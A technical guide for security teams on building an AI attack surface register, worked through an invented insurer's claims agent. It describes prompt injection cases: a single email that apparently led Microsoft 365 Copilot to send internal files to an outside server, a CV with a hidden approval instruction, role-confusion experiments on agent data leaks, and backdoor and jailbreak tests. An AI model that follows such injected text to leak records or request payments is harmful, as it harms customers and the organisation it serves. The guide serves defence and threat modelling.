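# Building an AI attack surface register: linking threat actors, entry points and reachable assets

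## What an AI attack surface register is, and the system used as an example

An AI attack surface register is a structured record that a security team keeps of an organisation's AI systems. For each system, it links the people who might attack it to the places where they could get in, and to what they could reach from there. That includes data, credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems), and powers such as requesting a payment.

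The team writes down a chain of facts that together make an attack possible. For example, an outsider can send an email to a company whose AI assistant reads it, can query the customer database and can also send mail. Each fact is unremarkable on its own, and often a different person in the company knows each one, but together they give the outsider a way to steal customer records.

In June 2025, Aim Security researchers demonstrated a chain of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and files. According to ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics*, a single email could cause Copilot to retrieve internal files and send them to an outside server without the user doing anything. Microsoft closed the path within days and reported that customers were unaffected. The email contained ordinary text and exploited no software flaw, so a team that looked only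 for faulty code would have found little.

### Where the idea of an attack surface comes from

The idea of an attack surface took shape at Microsoft. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, advised readers to install only the product features they need, so that less code is open to future attacks. In the same year, Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack, such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone may overwrite. At the time, the industry commonly measured security by counting the bugs found in a system's code or the number of times the system appeared in public vulnerability bulletins. Bug counts miss bugs that nobody has found yet, and bulletin counts don't reflect how a particular machine is set up.

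They sorted these opportunities along three dimensions. The first is targets and enablers: targets are the programs and data an attacker wants to control, and enablers are those the attacker uses to gain that control. The second is channels and protocols, which are the connections the attacker uses to reach those programs and data, and the rules for those connections. The third is access rights, which determine what each user or program may do with each resource. More targets, more channels and broader rights make the attack surface larger.

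One of their worked examples shows why it is useful to keep ways in separate from flaws. In 2002, the Windows component that displays web pages had a bug that could make it run an attacker's code when it processed an embedded object longer than 512 bytes. The browser and the mail program both used this component, so an attacker could deliver the object on a web page or in an email. A company that blocked suspicious websites would still have been exposed to the same bug through email.

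Howard and colleagues also compared versions of Windows on 20 kinds of opportunity and found Windows Server 2003 in its default state far less exposed than its predecessors. They called the work only a first step and acknowledged a weakness in the sum. It added up each category separately, so a socket opened by a service with administrator rights scored the same as one opened by a service with ordinary rights. A register records the link between a way in and the privilege behind it, which the sum left out.

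In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) later developed the count into a formal metric, and this field still uses their terms "entry point", "exit point", "channel" and "untrusted data". An entry point is a place where an actor's data, instructions or code can enter the system. An exit point is a place where data leaves the system and an actor may be able to read it. A channel is the connection that carries the data, such as a chat session or a mail protocol. Untrusted data is any data that someone the system does not trust can write, and it may stay in a file or a database for months before the system reads it.

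The attack surface is every point where someone untrusted can put data into a system, take data out or change a component. OWASP's *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, an archived draft page from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also includes users' roles and the sensitivity of the data, which makes its description close to what a register holds.

An attack surface depends on who is attacking. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for AI agents, defines it as an interface through which an adversary can influence an agent "under a given access assumption". A stranger who can only type into a chat window faces a smaller surface than an employee who can also edit the documents behind it. A trust boundary, a line where the level of trust or privilege changes, separates the two. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, draws such lines around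 three zones of a typical AI service: the user's browser, which the operator should assume to be compromised; the interface that checks requests; and the models and databases behind it, which the operator controls.

### How it differs from an inventory, a threat model and a risk register

Most security teams already keep documents that overlap with a register. The quickest way to tell these documents from a register is to check what a single line contains.

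| Document | One line records | A line about an insurer's claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Something the organisation has | The assistant, its model and the team that runs them |
| Threat model | A threat to one design | Hidden text in an attachment could steer the assistant |
| Risk register | A risk and its owner | Loss of customer data through the assistant; owner: head of claims |
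| Attack surface register | A link from an actor to an asset | An outsider can email the assistant, and the assistant can read every customer's record |

The register takes its list of systems and parts from the inventory. An AI bill of materials is a special form of inventory for AI, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services that make up a system. It can show that the assistant uses a certain model, but it doesn't necessarily show who could replace that model.

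The register owes more to threat modelling, which is the source of the concepts of entry points, trust boundaries and attack paths. No Starch Press describes the usual procedure as fixing the system's boundaries, identifying the assets, mapping how data flows and then listing the threats. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid object that under existing frameworks, defenders assess one attack at a time against one product, so they have to go through the product again for each new attack. They would rather have defenders start from the assets, work out once how each weakness could affect them, and use the result for many attacks. A register also relies on reusing the analysis, but it covers a wider range of assets. The researchers' eight types of asset, among them inputs, datasets and model parameters, are all parts of the AI or information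 about it. In a register, an asset is anything whose theft, corruption, misuse or loss would do harm. With an AI assistant, the assets whose compromise would do the most harm are often things it merely has access to.

A risk register lists what could go wrong for managers, usually with a likelihood and an impact, and names someone accountable for each item. An attack surface register also names owners, and it supplies evidence for the risk register. For example, an open path to customer records is a reason to add a risk or raise the rating of an existing one. Some risks will stay on the list permanently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. The reason is how these AI systems take in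 text.

### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the text in its context. The context is all the text the model is given for one answer, including the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents the system has looked up, and the results of earlier actions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that it also includes the descriptions of available tools.

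Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and adding them to the model's context before it answers. Usually, an embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, which is stored in a database. When a question comes in, the system picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Anyone who can edit the documents can therefore insert text into the model's context.

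In an agent, the model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as querying a database or sending an email. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to such systems, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, calls a tool and plans again. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. An outside company may run the server, in which case that company decides what text the server returns to the agent.

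Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in content that the system reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for an interview, and the model approves him.

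SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, has been known for nearly thirty years. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never execute the input. David C argues that no such fix exists for an LLM, because the model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers can mark untrusted text with delimiters, labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary.

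Experiments point the same way. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of how well models make this separation and applied it to nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for it. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and was still useful. Those models are now old, but research on newer ones has found a likely cause. Developers label each stretch of the context with a role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal state, which role it assigns to a piece of text. The assigned role followed the text's style. In one case they labelled an entire conversation as user input, but the classifiers still gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning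 an 85 per cent probability of being its reasoning and only 2 per cent of being user input.

In the same paper, Ye and colleagues hid a plain command on a web page that an agent had to summarise, and most of the models ignored it in at least 98 of 100 attempts. But over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the model was least confused about roles to 70 per cent where it was most confused. A low average success rate should therefore give defenders little reassurance, because the attacker chooses the wording.

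Could better training close the gap altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. A model turns each token into numbers by one fixed rule, so the word "send" in the developer's instructions and the word "send" in a stranger's email start out identical. Now take the internal representations of trusted text as one distribution and those of untrusted text as another. If both kinds are equally likely, the best possible guess about where a given representation came from goes wrong with probability

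P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. A distance of 0.9 still leaves an error of 5 per cent. The error vanishes only if there is no overlap.

Instructions and data obviously overlap at the level of single tokens, because they share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the two also overlap deeper in the network, where the model has taken the surrounding words into account. This assumption is the weak spot, because training might separate instructions from data in those layers. Their result also rules out only a guarantee against attacks, and does not show how often attacks succeed. It does not cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

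A team filling in a register doesn't need the theorem and can simply assume that any text in the context may act as an instruction, whoever wrote it. David C recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The important question is then which privileges the model has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent all harm, because false data can do harm without containing instructions. For example, a forged repair bill could send a payment to the wrong bank account just by listing that account.

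### The claims assistant

The example system is an AI agent that handles claims for an invented insurance company. Customers report damage in a chat window or by email, with photographs and bills attached. The agent sends attachments to another company's MCP server, which converts them to plain text, and uses RAG to look up the insurer's handling rules in a staff wiki. It reads the customer's record and, if the claim appears to be in order, files a payment request, which a human must approve. Then it replies to the customer. It keeps notes between sessions so that customers don't have to explain a claim again.

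| Identifier | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| **Entry points** | |
| E1 | Customer chat |
| E2 | Inbound email with attachments |
| E3 | A wiki that staff can edit, indexed for retrieval |
| E4 | The third-party MCP server that converts documents |
| E5 | The embedding model, downloaded from a public hub |
| **Exit points** | |
| X1 | Outbound email |
| X2 | The chat reply |
| X3 | Calls to the conversion server |
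| **Assets** | |
| A1 | All customers' records |
| A2 | Authority to request payments (a human approves each) |
| A3 | The service-account credentials of the host, the machine on which the assistant runs |
| A4 | Integrity of the wiki index |
| **Threat actors** | |
| T1 | An outsider who can send email |
| T2 | A customer |
| T3 | An employee with wiki rights |
| T4 | Whoever controls the conversion server |
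| T5 | Whoever controls the hub account that publishes the embedding model |

Two parts of the system appear twice. The conversion server is an entry point because its text goes into the context, and an exit point because the insurer's documents go out to it. The wiki is an entry point for anyone who can edit it, and its index is also an asset to protect, since a false rule there would affect every claim the assistant checks against it. E5, the embedding model, differs from the other entry points because an attacker tampers with the model itself instead of sending a message through it, and so changes which wiki pages the assistant reads.

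Asset A1 is all customer records because the assistant's database permission covers all of them, even though it needs only one customer's record to handle a claim. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, finds that agents frequently hold tokens for mail, payment and cloud services, and that their misuse is so damaging because permissions are overly broad. A2 is narrower than it may look, because the assistant can request a payment but cannot make one. An attacker who reaches A2 still has to get past the person who approves the request.

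The notes have no identifier, because no outsider writes to them directly. Text from a chat or an email can still end up in them and re-enter the context weeks later, during an unrelated task. *MATRA* lists long-term memory among the components that can carry an attack from one session to the next.

The actors T4 and T5 are positions rather than particular people. Whoever controls the conversion server counts as T4, whether that is the company that sells the service, a dishonest employee there, or an intruder in its network, because each can do the same things to the documents. The actors also overlap. A customer can write an email too, so T2 has all of T1's access as well as the chat.

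## The structure of the register: tables, fields and links

The claims assistant has five entry points, three exit points, four assets and five threat actors. Recording them in one spreadsheet, with a row for each danger and columns for the attacker, the entry point and the target, would repeat the same facts in several rows. For example, an outsider (T1) and a customer (T2) can both use inbound email (E2), and the assistant that reads it can look up all customers' records (A1) and request payments (A2). These combinations alone take four rows, two of which record that the assistant's account can read every customer's record. The rows for the chat, the wiki and the conversion server would repeat it again.

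Suppose the insurer now restricts that account to reading only the record of the customer whose claim is open. Someone has to find and correct every row that mentions the old permission. Any row they miss will still show a path that no longer exists. If the insurer widens a permission instead, a missed row will leave out a path that has just opened. Putting several values into one cell doesn't help either. The register exists to record which actor can reach which asset, and a cell with "T1, T2, T3" next to a cell with "A1, A2, A4" doesn't show that.

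Database designers avoid this problem by using several tables that store each fact once and refer to each other by identifier. In the register, the account's permission becomes a single row, and every attack path that depends on it points to that row.

### The tables and their fields

Eleven tables are enough for the claims assistant. In the list below, "link" means the identifier of a row in another table. Every row also has its own identifier, an owner (the person or team responsible for it), the date someone last verified it and, except in evidence rows, a link to the evidence for it.

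| Table | Observed fields | Judged fields |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Name (text); purpose (text); status (planned, live, retired) | None |
| Components | System (link); type (model, agent, retriever, data store, memory, tool, host); operator (own organisation, supplier); runs as (account name); version (text) | None |
| Assets | Type (data, credential, model, authority to act); stored in (link) | Harm if read, altered, misused or lost (low, medium, high) |
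| Entry points | Component (link); channel (chat, email, document, tool result, download); login needed (yes, no); text reaches the context (yes, no); open to (links to actors) | None |
| Exit points | Component (link); channel (email, chat, call to a service); recipients (fixed, approved list, any); readable by (links to actors) | None |
| Trust boundaries | Outer side and inner side (text or link); check at the crossing (none, login, filter, human approval) | Trust in the outer side (low, medium, high) |
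| Actors | Position (outsider, customer, employee, supplier, publisher) | Capability (low, medium, high); aim (theft, fraud, sabotage) |
| Permissions | Account (text); asset (link); access (read, write, delete, request); scope (one record, some, all); human approval (yes, no) | Scope the task needs (one record, some, all) |
| Attack paths | Actor, entry point, components, permissions, asset, exit point (links); what the actor gains (nine values, explained below); test result (works, fails, untested) | Likelihood and impact |
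| Controls | Type (filter, approval, permission limit, monitoring); state (planned, on, off); steps covered (links); test result (text) | Expected effect (blocks, hinders, detects) |
| Evidence | Row supported (link); source (settings export, log, test, document, interview); basis (declared, observed); collected by (person or tool); collected on (date) | Confidence (low, medium, high) |

Nobody should fill in the attack paths by hand, since they follow from the other tables.

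The account a component runs under is easy to overlook because architecture diagrams rarely include it, but it is the only connection between the component and its permissions. An agent acts with the rights of its account, regardless of who wrote the text it is following. The claims assistant runs under the service account svc-claims, whose credentials are asset A3. If the insurer later runs a second assistant under the same account, that assistant also gets access to every customer's record. A reviewer can spot this in the register because the same account name appears in both component rows.

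The nine values for what an actor gains come from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who divide reading and writing more finely than most access settings do. An actor may read all of an asset, read part of it, infer its contents from side effects, or observe only when and how often the system uses it. For writing, the actor may change the asset at will, change it within limits, influence it through something it depends on, or add to it without being able to read it. The ninth value, withholding, means denying others the use of the asset.

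Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "contribute" for the ability to add without reading, which is the ability behind prompt injection. T1 has no account at the insurer and can't see the assistant's context, so an ordinary access review would record no access for it. But T1 controls every word of an email that ends up in the context. Under their rule for such cases, control over a part usually amounts to weaker control over the whole, so full control of the email becomes "contribute" over the context.

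Each control's entry needs a test result because a control can be switched on and still have little effect. In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) tried 100 jailbreak prompts, which aim to make a model ignore its safety rules, on Mistral Small 3.1. The model produced harmful output for 78 per cent of the applicable prompts without the official safety measure and 70 per cent with it. This was a small test of one model, but a register with only an on/off field would have recorded the measure as a working control.

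### Facts, judgements and gaps

Anyone with the right login can check whether svc-claims may read every customer's record, and two people who check on the same day should get the same answer. How likely an outsider is to exploit that permission is a judgement, and two competent people may well disagree about it. The register needs a date and a source for each fact, because facts go out of date, and a name and a reason for each judgement, so that the next person can argue with it.

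IriusRisk's *Open Threat Model (OTM)*, a file format for exchanging threat models, gives each zone of a system a "trust rating". In one of its sample files, the zone "Private Secured" has a rating of 100. In another, a zone with the same name and identifier has a rating of 10, and neither file gives a reason. In a live register, a reader couldn't tell whether the network had changed or only the person rating it.

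Likelihood and impact should also stay in separate fields, however the team estimates them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that multiplying the two makes rare but severe failures look unimportant. If the register stores only the product, readers can't distinguish a rare, severe failure from a frequent, minor one.

Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it really operates, which is often messier than the version in the design documents. The evidence table therefore separates what someone has declared from what someone has observed. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes a planned file format that likewise separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it has done. The format would also let a supplier and an independent auditor make contradictory claims in one file, each under their own name and with their own evidence.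 A register should allow this too. If the company behind the conversion server declares that it deletes documents after conversion and a test finds an old one, both rows should stay until someone resolves the conflict.

An empty cell in the register might mean "no", "nobody has looked" or "the supplier won't tell us". New US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the parts of a program, addresses the same ambiguity by requiring authors to distinguish between data they lack and data they are withholding, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026). It makes sense to allow "unknown" and "withheld" in every field of the register. The team can then check unknown values, and either ask the supplier about withheld ones or make a cautious assumption.

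### A complete record for inbound email

The record below is an export for entry point E2. The export program follows the links from E2 and copies the linked rows into the record, so that a reader or another program gets everything at once. The register itself still holds each of these rows only once.

```json
{
  "id": "E2",
  "name": "Inbound email with attachments",
  "owner": "Claims IT team",
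  "channel": "email",
  "login_needed": false,
  "reaches_context": true,
  "open_to": ["T1", "T2"],
  "trust_boundary": {
    "id": "TB-1",
    "outer_side": "public email",
    "inner_side": "COMP-1",
    "check": "none"
  },
  "component": {
    "id": "COMP-1",
    "system": "Claims assistant",
    "type": "agent",
    "operator": "own organisation",
    "runs_as": "svc-claims",
    "permissions": [
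      {"id": "PERM-1", "asset": "A1", "access": "read",
       "scope": "all", "human_approval": false},
      {"id": "PERM-2", "asset": "A2", "access": "request",
       "scope": "all", "human_approval": true}
    ],
    "exit_points": [
      {"id": "X1", "recipients": "unknown", "readable_by": ["T1", "T2"]},
      {"id": "X2", "recipients": "fixed", "readable_by": ["T2"]},
      {"id": "X3", "recipients": "fixed", "readable_by": ["T4"]}
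    ]
  },
  "controls": [],
  "judgements": [
    {"about": "PERM-1", "field": "scope_needed", "value": "one record",
     "by": "Head of claims", "on": "2026-09-16",
     "reason": "A claim concerns one customer"}
  ],
  "external_ids": [
    {"list": "MITRE ATLAS", "id": "AML.T0051.001", "checked": "2026-09-16"},
    {"list": "OWASP LLM", "id": "LLM01:2025", "checked": "2026-09-16"},
    {"list": "OWASP Agentic", "id": "ASI01", "checked": "2026-09-16"}
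  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "EV-1", "supports": "E2", "source": "settings export",
     "basis": "observed", "collected_on": "2026-09-14"},
    {"id": "EV-2", "supports": "PERM-1", "source": "settings export",
     "basis": "observed", "collected_on": "2026-09-14"},
    {"id": "EV-3", "supports": "PERM-2", "source": "document",
     "basis": "declared", "collected_on": "2026-09-14"}
  ],
  "last_verified": "2026-09-14"
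}
```

For a meeting with the head of claims, the same record fits in one row:

| ID | Way in | Who can use it | Runs as | What the assistant can do | Ways out | Owner | Last verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | Email with attachments, no login | Outsider (T1), customer (T2) | svc-claims | Read all customers' records (A1); request payments, which a human approves (A2) | Email (X1), chat (X2), conversion server (X3) | Claims IT team | 14 September 2026, from settings; approval step from a document only |

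Two entries in the record show checks that still need to be done. The recipients of outbound email are unknown because nobody has checked whether the mail tool can write to any address or only reply to the sender. T1 can read the reply to its own email in either case, so the path to X1 doesn't depend on the result. The second entry cites a design document as evidence that a human approves payments. Until someone has tried to get a payment through without approval, the insurer is relying on a control that has been declared but not tested.

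The register records the judgement about PERM-1 alongside the permission, without overwriting it. The difference between the two is the strongest reason to narrow the permission.

### Where to start filling it in

Because the tables are linked, a team can start with any of them, but the order affects what the team notices early and what it may miss.

Teams can start from the assets, as Microsoft recommends. Microsoft adds that teams often neglect abstract assets, such as users' trust in the system or the correctness of its output. It also advises asking what the system should never do. At the insurer, the head of claims might answer that the assistant must never pay a claim without a human decision, which would put A2 near the top of the list.

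Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn the asset-centric approach into a procedure. Defenders go through each stage of building and running the system, list its AI assets, and note what an adversary could gain over each one. When a component comes from outside, they write down an assumption about it and justify it, for example by the producer's reputation or records of the component's origin. Separately, they list the minimum that each known attack requires. A backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a hidden trigger, requires both the ability to add to the training data and the ability to put the trigger into later inputs. The defenders then compare the two lists. If an attack's requirements are met, it is in scope. Otherwise, they record why it isn't.

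For a new attack, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues repeat only the breakdown and the comparison. The main effort is building the initial list of attacks, which they were still developing in 2025. A ready-made list of assets also saves less work than one might hope, because an insurer that copied their eight asset types, or Karagjaur's similar list, would probably leave out the authority to request payments.

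Starting from the entry points takes less work. The team marks every place on the architecture diagram where outside data comes in. Microsoft puts mapping untrusted data first among its three suggestions for getting started, even though its heading reads "Start with assets, not attacks". In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, security consultant Schneider (2026) allots one day to this map and reports that most teams find entry points they hadn't considered. However, the resulting list contains no priorities. The customer chat and the downloaded embedding model each get a row, but neither row shows which assets an attacker could reach from there.

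The remaining option is Schneider's own method, which starts from attack scenarios. He objects to the usual component-by-component review because every component can pass while the system as a whole fails. His example is an email assistant checked against STRIDE, a list of threat types such as spoofing and tampering. The mailbox has authentication, the retrieval step filters its input, access to the model is controlled, and the tools check permissions, so nothing is obviously broken. Yet the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot went through a chain of this kind, with every component working as designed.

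The team follows an attack through the system instead of inspecting each part separately. It divides the system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents), picks an entry point, and traces what malicious text could do in each zone. It then writes down the attacker's goal in the format product teams use to describe features. For T1, this could be: "As an outsider who can send email, I want the assistant to mail me other customers' records, so that I can sell them." This sentence contains an actor, an entry point, an asset and an exit point, so the team can turn it almost directly into a row of the path table.

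For the worst scenarios, the team then draws an attack tree. The tree has the goal at the top and the conditions that must all hold below it: the email reaches the context, the model follows the email's instructions, the account can read other customers' records, and the answer goes somewhere T1 can read. Some conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, the instructions can be in the body of the email or in an attachment. A defender can stop the attack by reliably preventing any one of the necessary conditions, but blocking attachments is not enough because the instructions can still arrive in the body.

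Scenarios take more time and more people. Schneider suggests running a first workshop within a week and finishing a first tree within a month. Scenarios also cover only what the participants think of, which is presumably why he ends with a check against a seven-layer model of AI systems, to catch parts that no scenario covered.

Nobody has shown which starting point finds the most attacks. Schneider draws on his consulting practice, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate their method on two example systems without comparing it with another. For a first register, entry points seem sensible to start with, because a team can list them quickly and every later step needs them. Permissions come next, and scenarios are worth the effort for systems whose permissions look alarming.

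### Identifiers from outside lists

The E2 record contains three identifiers that other organisations maintain. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, arranged by stage of attack from reconnaissance to data theft and other damage. AML.T0051 is the ATLAS identifier for prompt injection, and the ending .001 marks the indirect kind. OWASP publishes a list of the top ten risks for LLM applications and a separate one for agents. Prompt injection is LLM01 in the 2025 edition of the LLM list.

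These identifiers let a team search its register for a technique mentioned in a security bulletin and look up the defences that OWASP recommends for a risk. They also help a supplier and a customer confirm that they are discussing the same technique or risk. The team should store the edition or the date of the check with each number, because numbers get reused. In the first version of OWASP's LLM list, LLM06 meant the disclosure of sensitive information, but in the 2025 edition it means giving an application too much power to act.

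The agentic list attaches to the claims assistant as follows:

| Identifier | Risk | Where it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Email (E2), chat (E1) |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The mail tool behind X1 |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | svc-claims and its permission on A1 |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Conversion server (E4), embedding model (E5) |
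| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Nothing known: the assistant has no tool for running code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | The assistant's notes, the wiki (E3) |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Nothing: there is only one agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | The wiki index (A4), where one false rule affects many claims |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The person who approves payments (A2) |
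| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent itself (COMP-1) |

The right-hand column is the valuable one, and a team that works only from the list never writes it. Such a team might enter "ASI01: relevant, input filter planned" without having to record that an outsider's email reaches an account with access to every customer's record. Karagjaur similarly argues that OWASP's LLM list collects top risks without modelling threats comprehensively.

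More is lost when a team maps one list onto another. In May 2026, OWASP published a table that links its ten agentic risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Schneider finds the table useful but notes its caveat that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For supply-chain risk, the table points to a requirement to vet suppliers, but that requirement covers providers of AI models and does not oblige a company to vet the author of an MCP server. The insurer could fully meet it without examining the company that converts its customers' documents. Schneider therefore keeps the attack tree as the main record and derives the certification paperwork from it. The same order suits a register, where the map of the system comes first and the identifiers are added to it as labels.

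### File formats

A register that only one program can open becomes unusable when that program is no longer available. Narayan (2026) complained in *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM* that threat models stay in the tool that made them and usually go out of date as soon as they are created. A common file format helps with the first problem.

Open Threat Model is the simplest candidate. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, launched it in March 2022 under a Creative Commons licence (*Open Threat Model Standard under a Creative Commons License*, 2022). A file is plain text in JSON or the similar notation YAML. It contains a version number, a project description, and top-level sections for diagrams and other representations, assets, components, data flows, trust zones, threats and mitigations.

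Much of the register fits into these sections. Systems become projects, controls become mitigations, and trust boundaries are the lines between trust zones. But the format has no top-level section for actors, permissions or evidence. A team that exported E2 this way could record that email flows into the assistant and that prompt injection threatens it, but would have no obvious place to record who can send the email, what svc-claims may read, or the evidence for any of this.

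The other candidate is CycloneDX, a standard for bills of materials. Version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), can already describe the outside services a system calls, whether they require authentication and whether data crosses a trust boundary. According to a proposal in the CycloneDX project to add threat models, some toolmakers want to use Open Threat Model in the short term and CycloneDX in the long term. Version 2.0 is supposed to add threat models, risk registers and a record of who made each claim, when, and on what evidence. OWASP has announced it for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma's approval in December.

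A team doesn't need to wait for either format. A small database, or a folder of JSON files like the E2 record, is enough for now, and a short script can export the parts that a partner's tool accepts. Keeping the identifiers fixed matters more, because a team can safely rename every field when it adopts a new format as long as PERM-1 still refers to the same permission.

### Who may read the register

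An intruder could use a finished register to plan an attack, because it shows which mailbox has no filter, which account can read everything, and which controls nobody has tested. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues similarly point out that the results of testing an AI model show an attacker where its weak spots are. The register should therefore appear in its own asset table, with a high rating for harm if read.

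The list of systems and owners can be open to most staff, and each owner also needs the rows for their own system. Only the security team and a few others need the attack paths, test results and evidence across all systems. A supplier such as the conversion company should get an extract about its own service. Evidence rows should name a credential but never contain it, since a pasted settings export can easily include a password.

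Write access needs the same care, because someone who can change a control from "off" to "on" can make an open path look closed. The register should therefore keep a history of who changed what.

The register has to be stored where none of the AI systems it lists can read it. At the insurer, this rules out the staff wiki, the obvious place for such a document. The claims assistant indexes the wiki for retrieval (E3), so the register could end up in the assistant's context, and from there in a reply to a customer. Any employee with wiki rights could also edit the register.

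## Finding the AI systems and keeping the list current

The insurer knows about its claims assistant because it ordered the system. It may not know about the claims handler who connected an agent on her laptop to her work mailbox, or about the test server that a developer set up in March and forgot. If a system isn't in the register, none of the attack paths through it are either, so the team has to find the systems before it can rely on the tables.

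Security teams call software that the IT department never approved "shadow IT", and AI software of this kind "shadow AI". *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites a 2025 global study in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. It also cites a survey by IBM, a vendor of security products, in which a fifth of organisations said that shadow AI had played a part in a breach, and 37 per cent had a policy for managing AI or for finding unapproved uses of it. IBM surveyed only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its figures may not hold for companies in general, and neither survey provides the count of systems that a register needs.

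### Where to look

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers and combined eleven sources because no single one covered them adequately. A company searching its own systems has different sources, but no single one of those is adequate either.

The easiest place to start is the listing that each cloud account and agent platform already keeps. An administrator can usually export a list of the agents and model services in an account, along with the accounts they run under. The export is reliable for that cloud account but shows nothing outside it. Some products combine several listings. For example, a Microsoft preview feature copies agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds into Microsoft's own registry. Reply's *Securing AI agents*, a blog post by a Microsoft partner, lists some agents that Microsoft's product still misses, such as those on personal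 devices that never connect to the company's network and those inside online products the company subscribes to. At the insurer, the cloud listing would include the claims assistant but not the conversion server (E4), which another company runs.

Many companies route their calls to language models through an AI gateway, a program that checks and logs each call. The log shows which key or account called which model and when, so it reveals which systems are in use. It leaves out calls that bypass the gateway, and systems that share a key look like one system. Comparing the log with the model provider's bill can reveal some of what is missing, because a key that appears on the bill but never in the log belongs to a system that bypasses the gateway.

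Code and configuration scans can find a system before it goes live. The team searches its code repositories for model providers' libraries and addresses, and for the files (often named mcp.json) that list the MCP servers an agent uses. These files are often the quickest way to learn what tools an agent has. Scans also turn up abandoned experiments, and they can't show whether a program is running or under which account. They miss agents that staff build in a visual builder without writing code. A code scan may be the only way to find the insurer's embedding model (E5), because once downloaded, the model runs on the insurer's own machine and makes no outside connections.

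The identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, lists the service accounts that programs run under and the outside applications that employees have allowed to read their mail, files or calendars. Employees usually grant this access through OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to another without sharing a password. The list of applications can reveal an AI note-taker that a whole department has connected to its calendars, and how much it may read. But an application's name doesn't always show that it uses AI, and many connections never appear on the list. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 30 per cent of 7,973 servers used OAuth. The rest accepted a fixed key or required no login at all, so an agent could connect to them without leaving a trace in the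 identity provider.

Network logs can reveal programs that nobody registered. Before a program contacts a model provider, it normally looks up the provider's address in the domain name system (DNS), and the DNS log records which machine made the request. The log doesn't show what the program is for, which account it uses or what data it sends. It also misses models that run on the machine itself, laptops that use a different DNS service at home, and purchased software whose supplier calls the model from its own servers.

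Agents on laptops run with the user's own permissions, so they have no service account for the identity provider to list. To find them, the team needs to scan the laptops. Microsoft offers a preview feature that checks devices the company has enrolled for supported local agents and MCP configurations. It will miss agents that Microsoft doesn't yet support and any agent on a device the company hasn't enrolled. Home-made scripts that call a model are also hard to find, because they can look like any other script.

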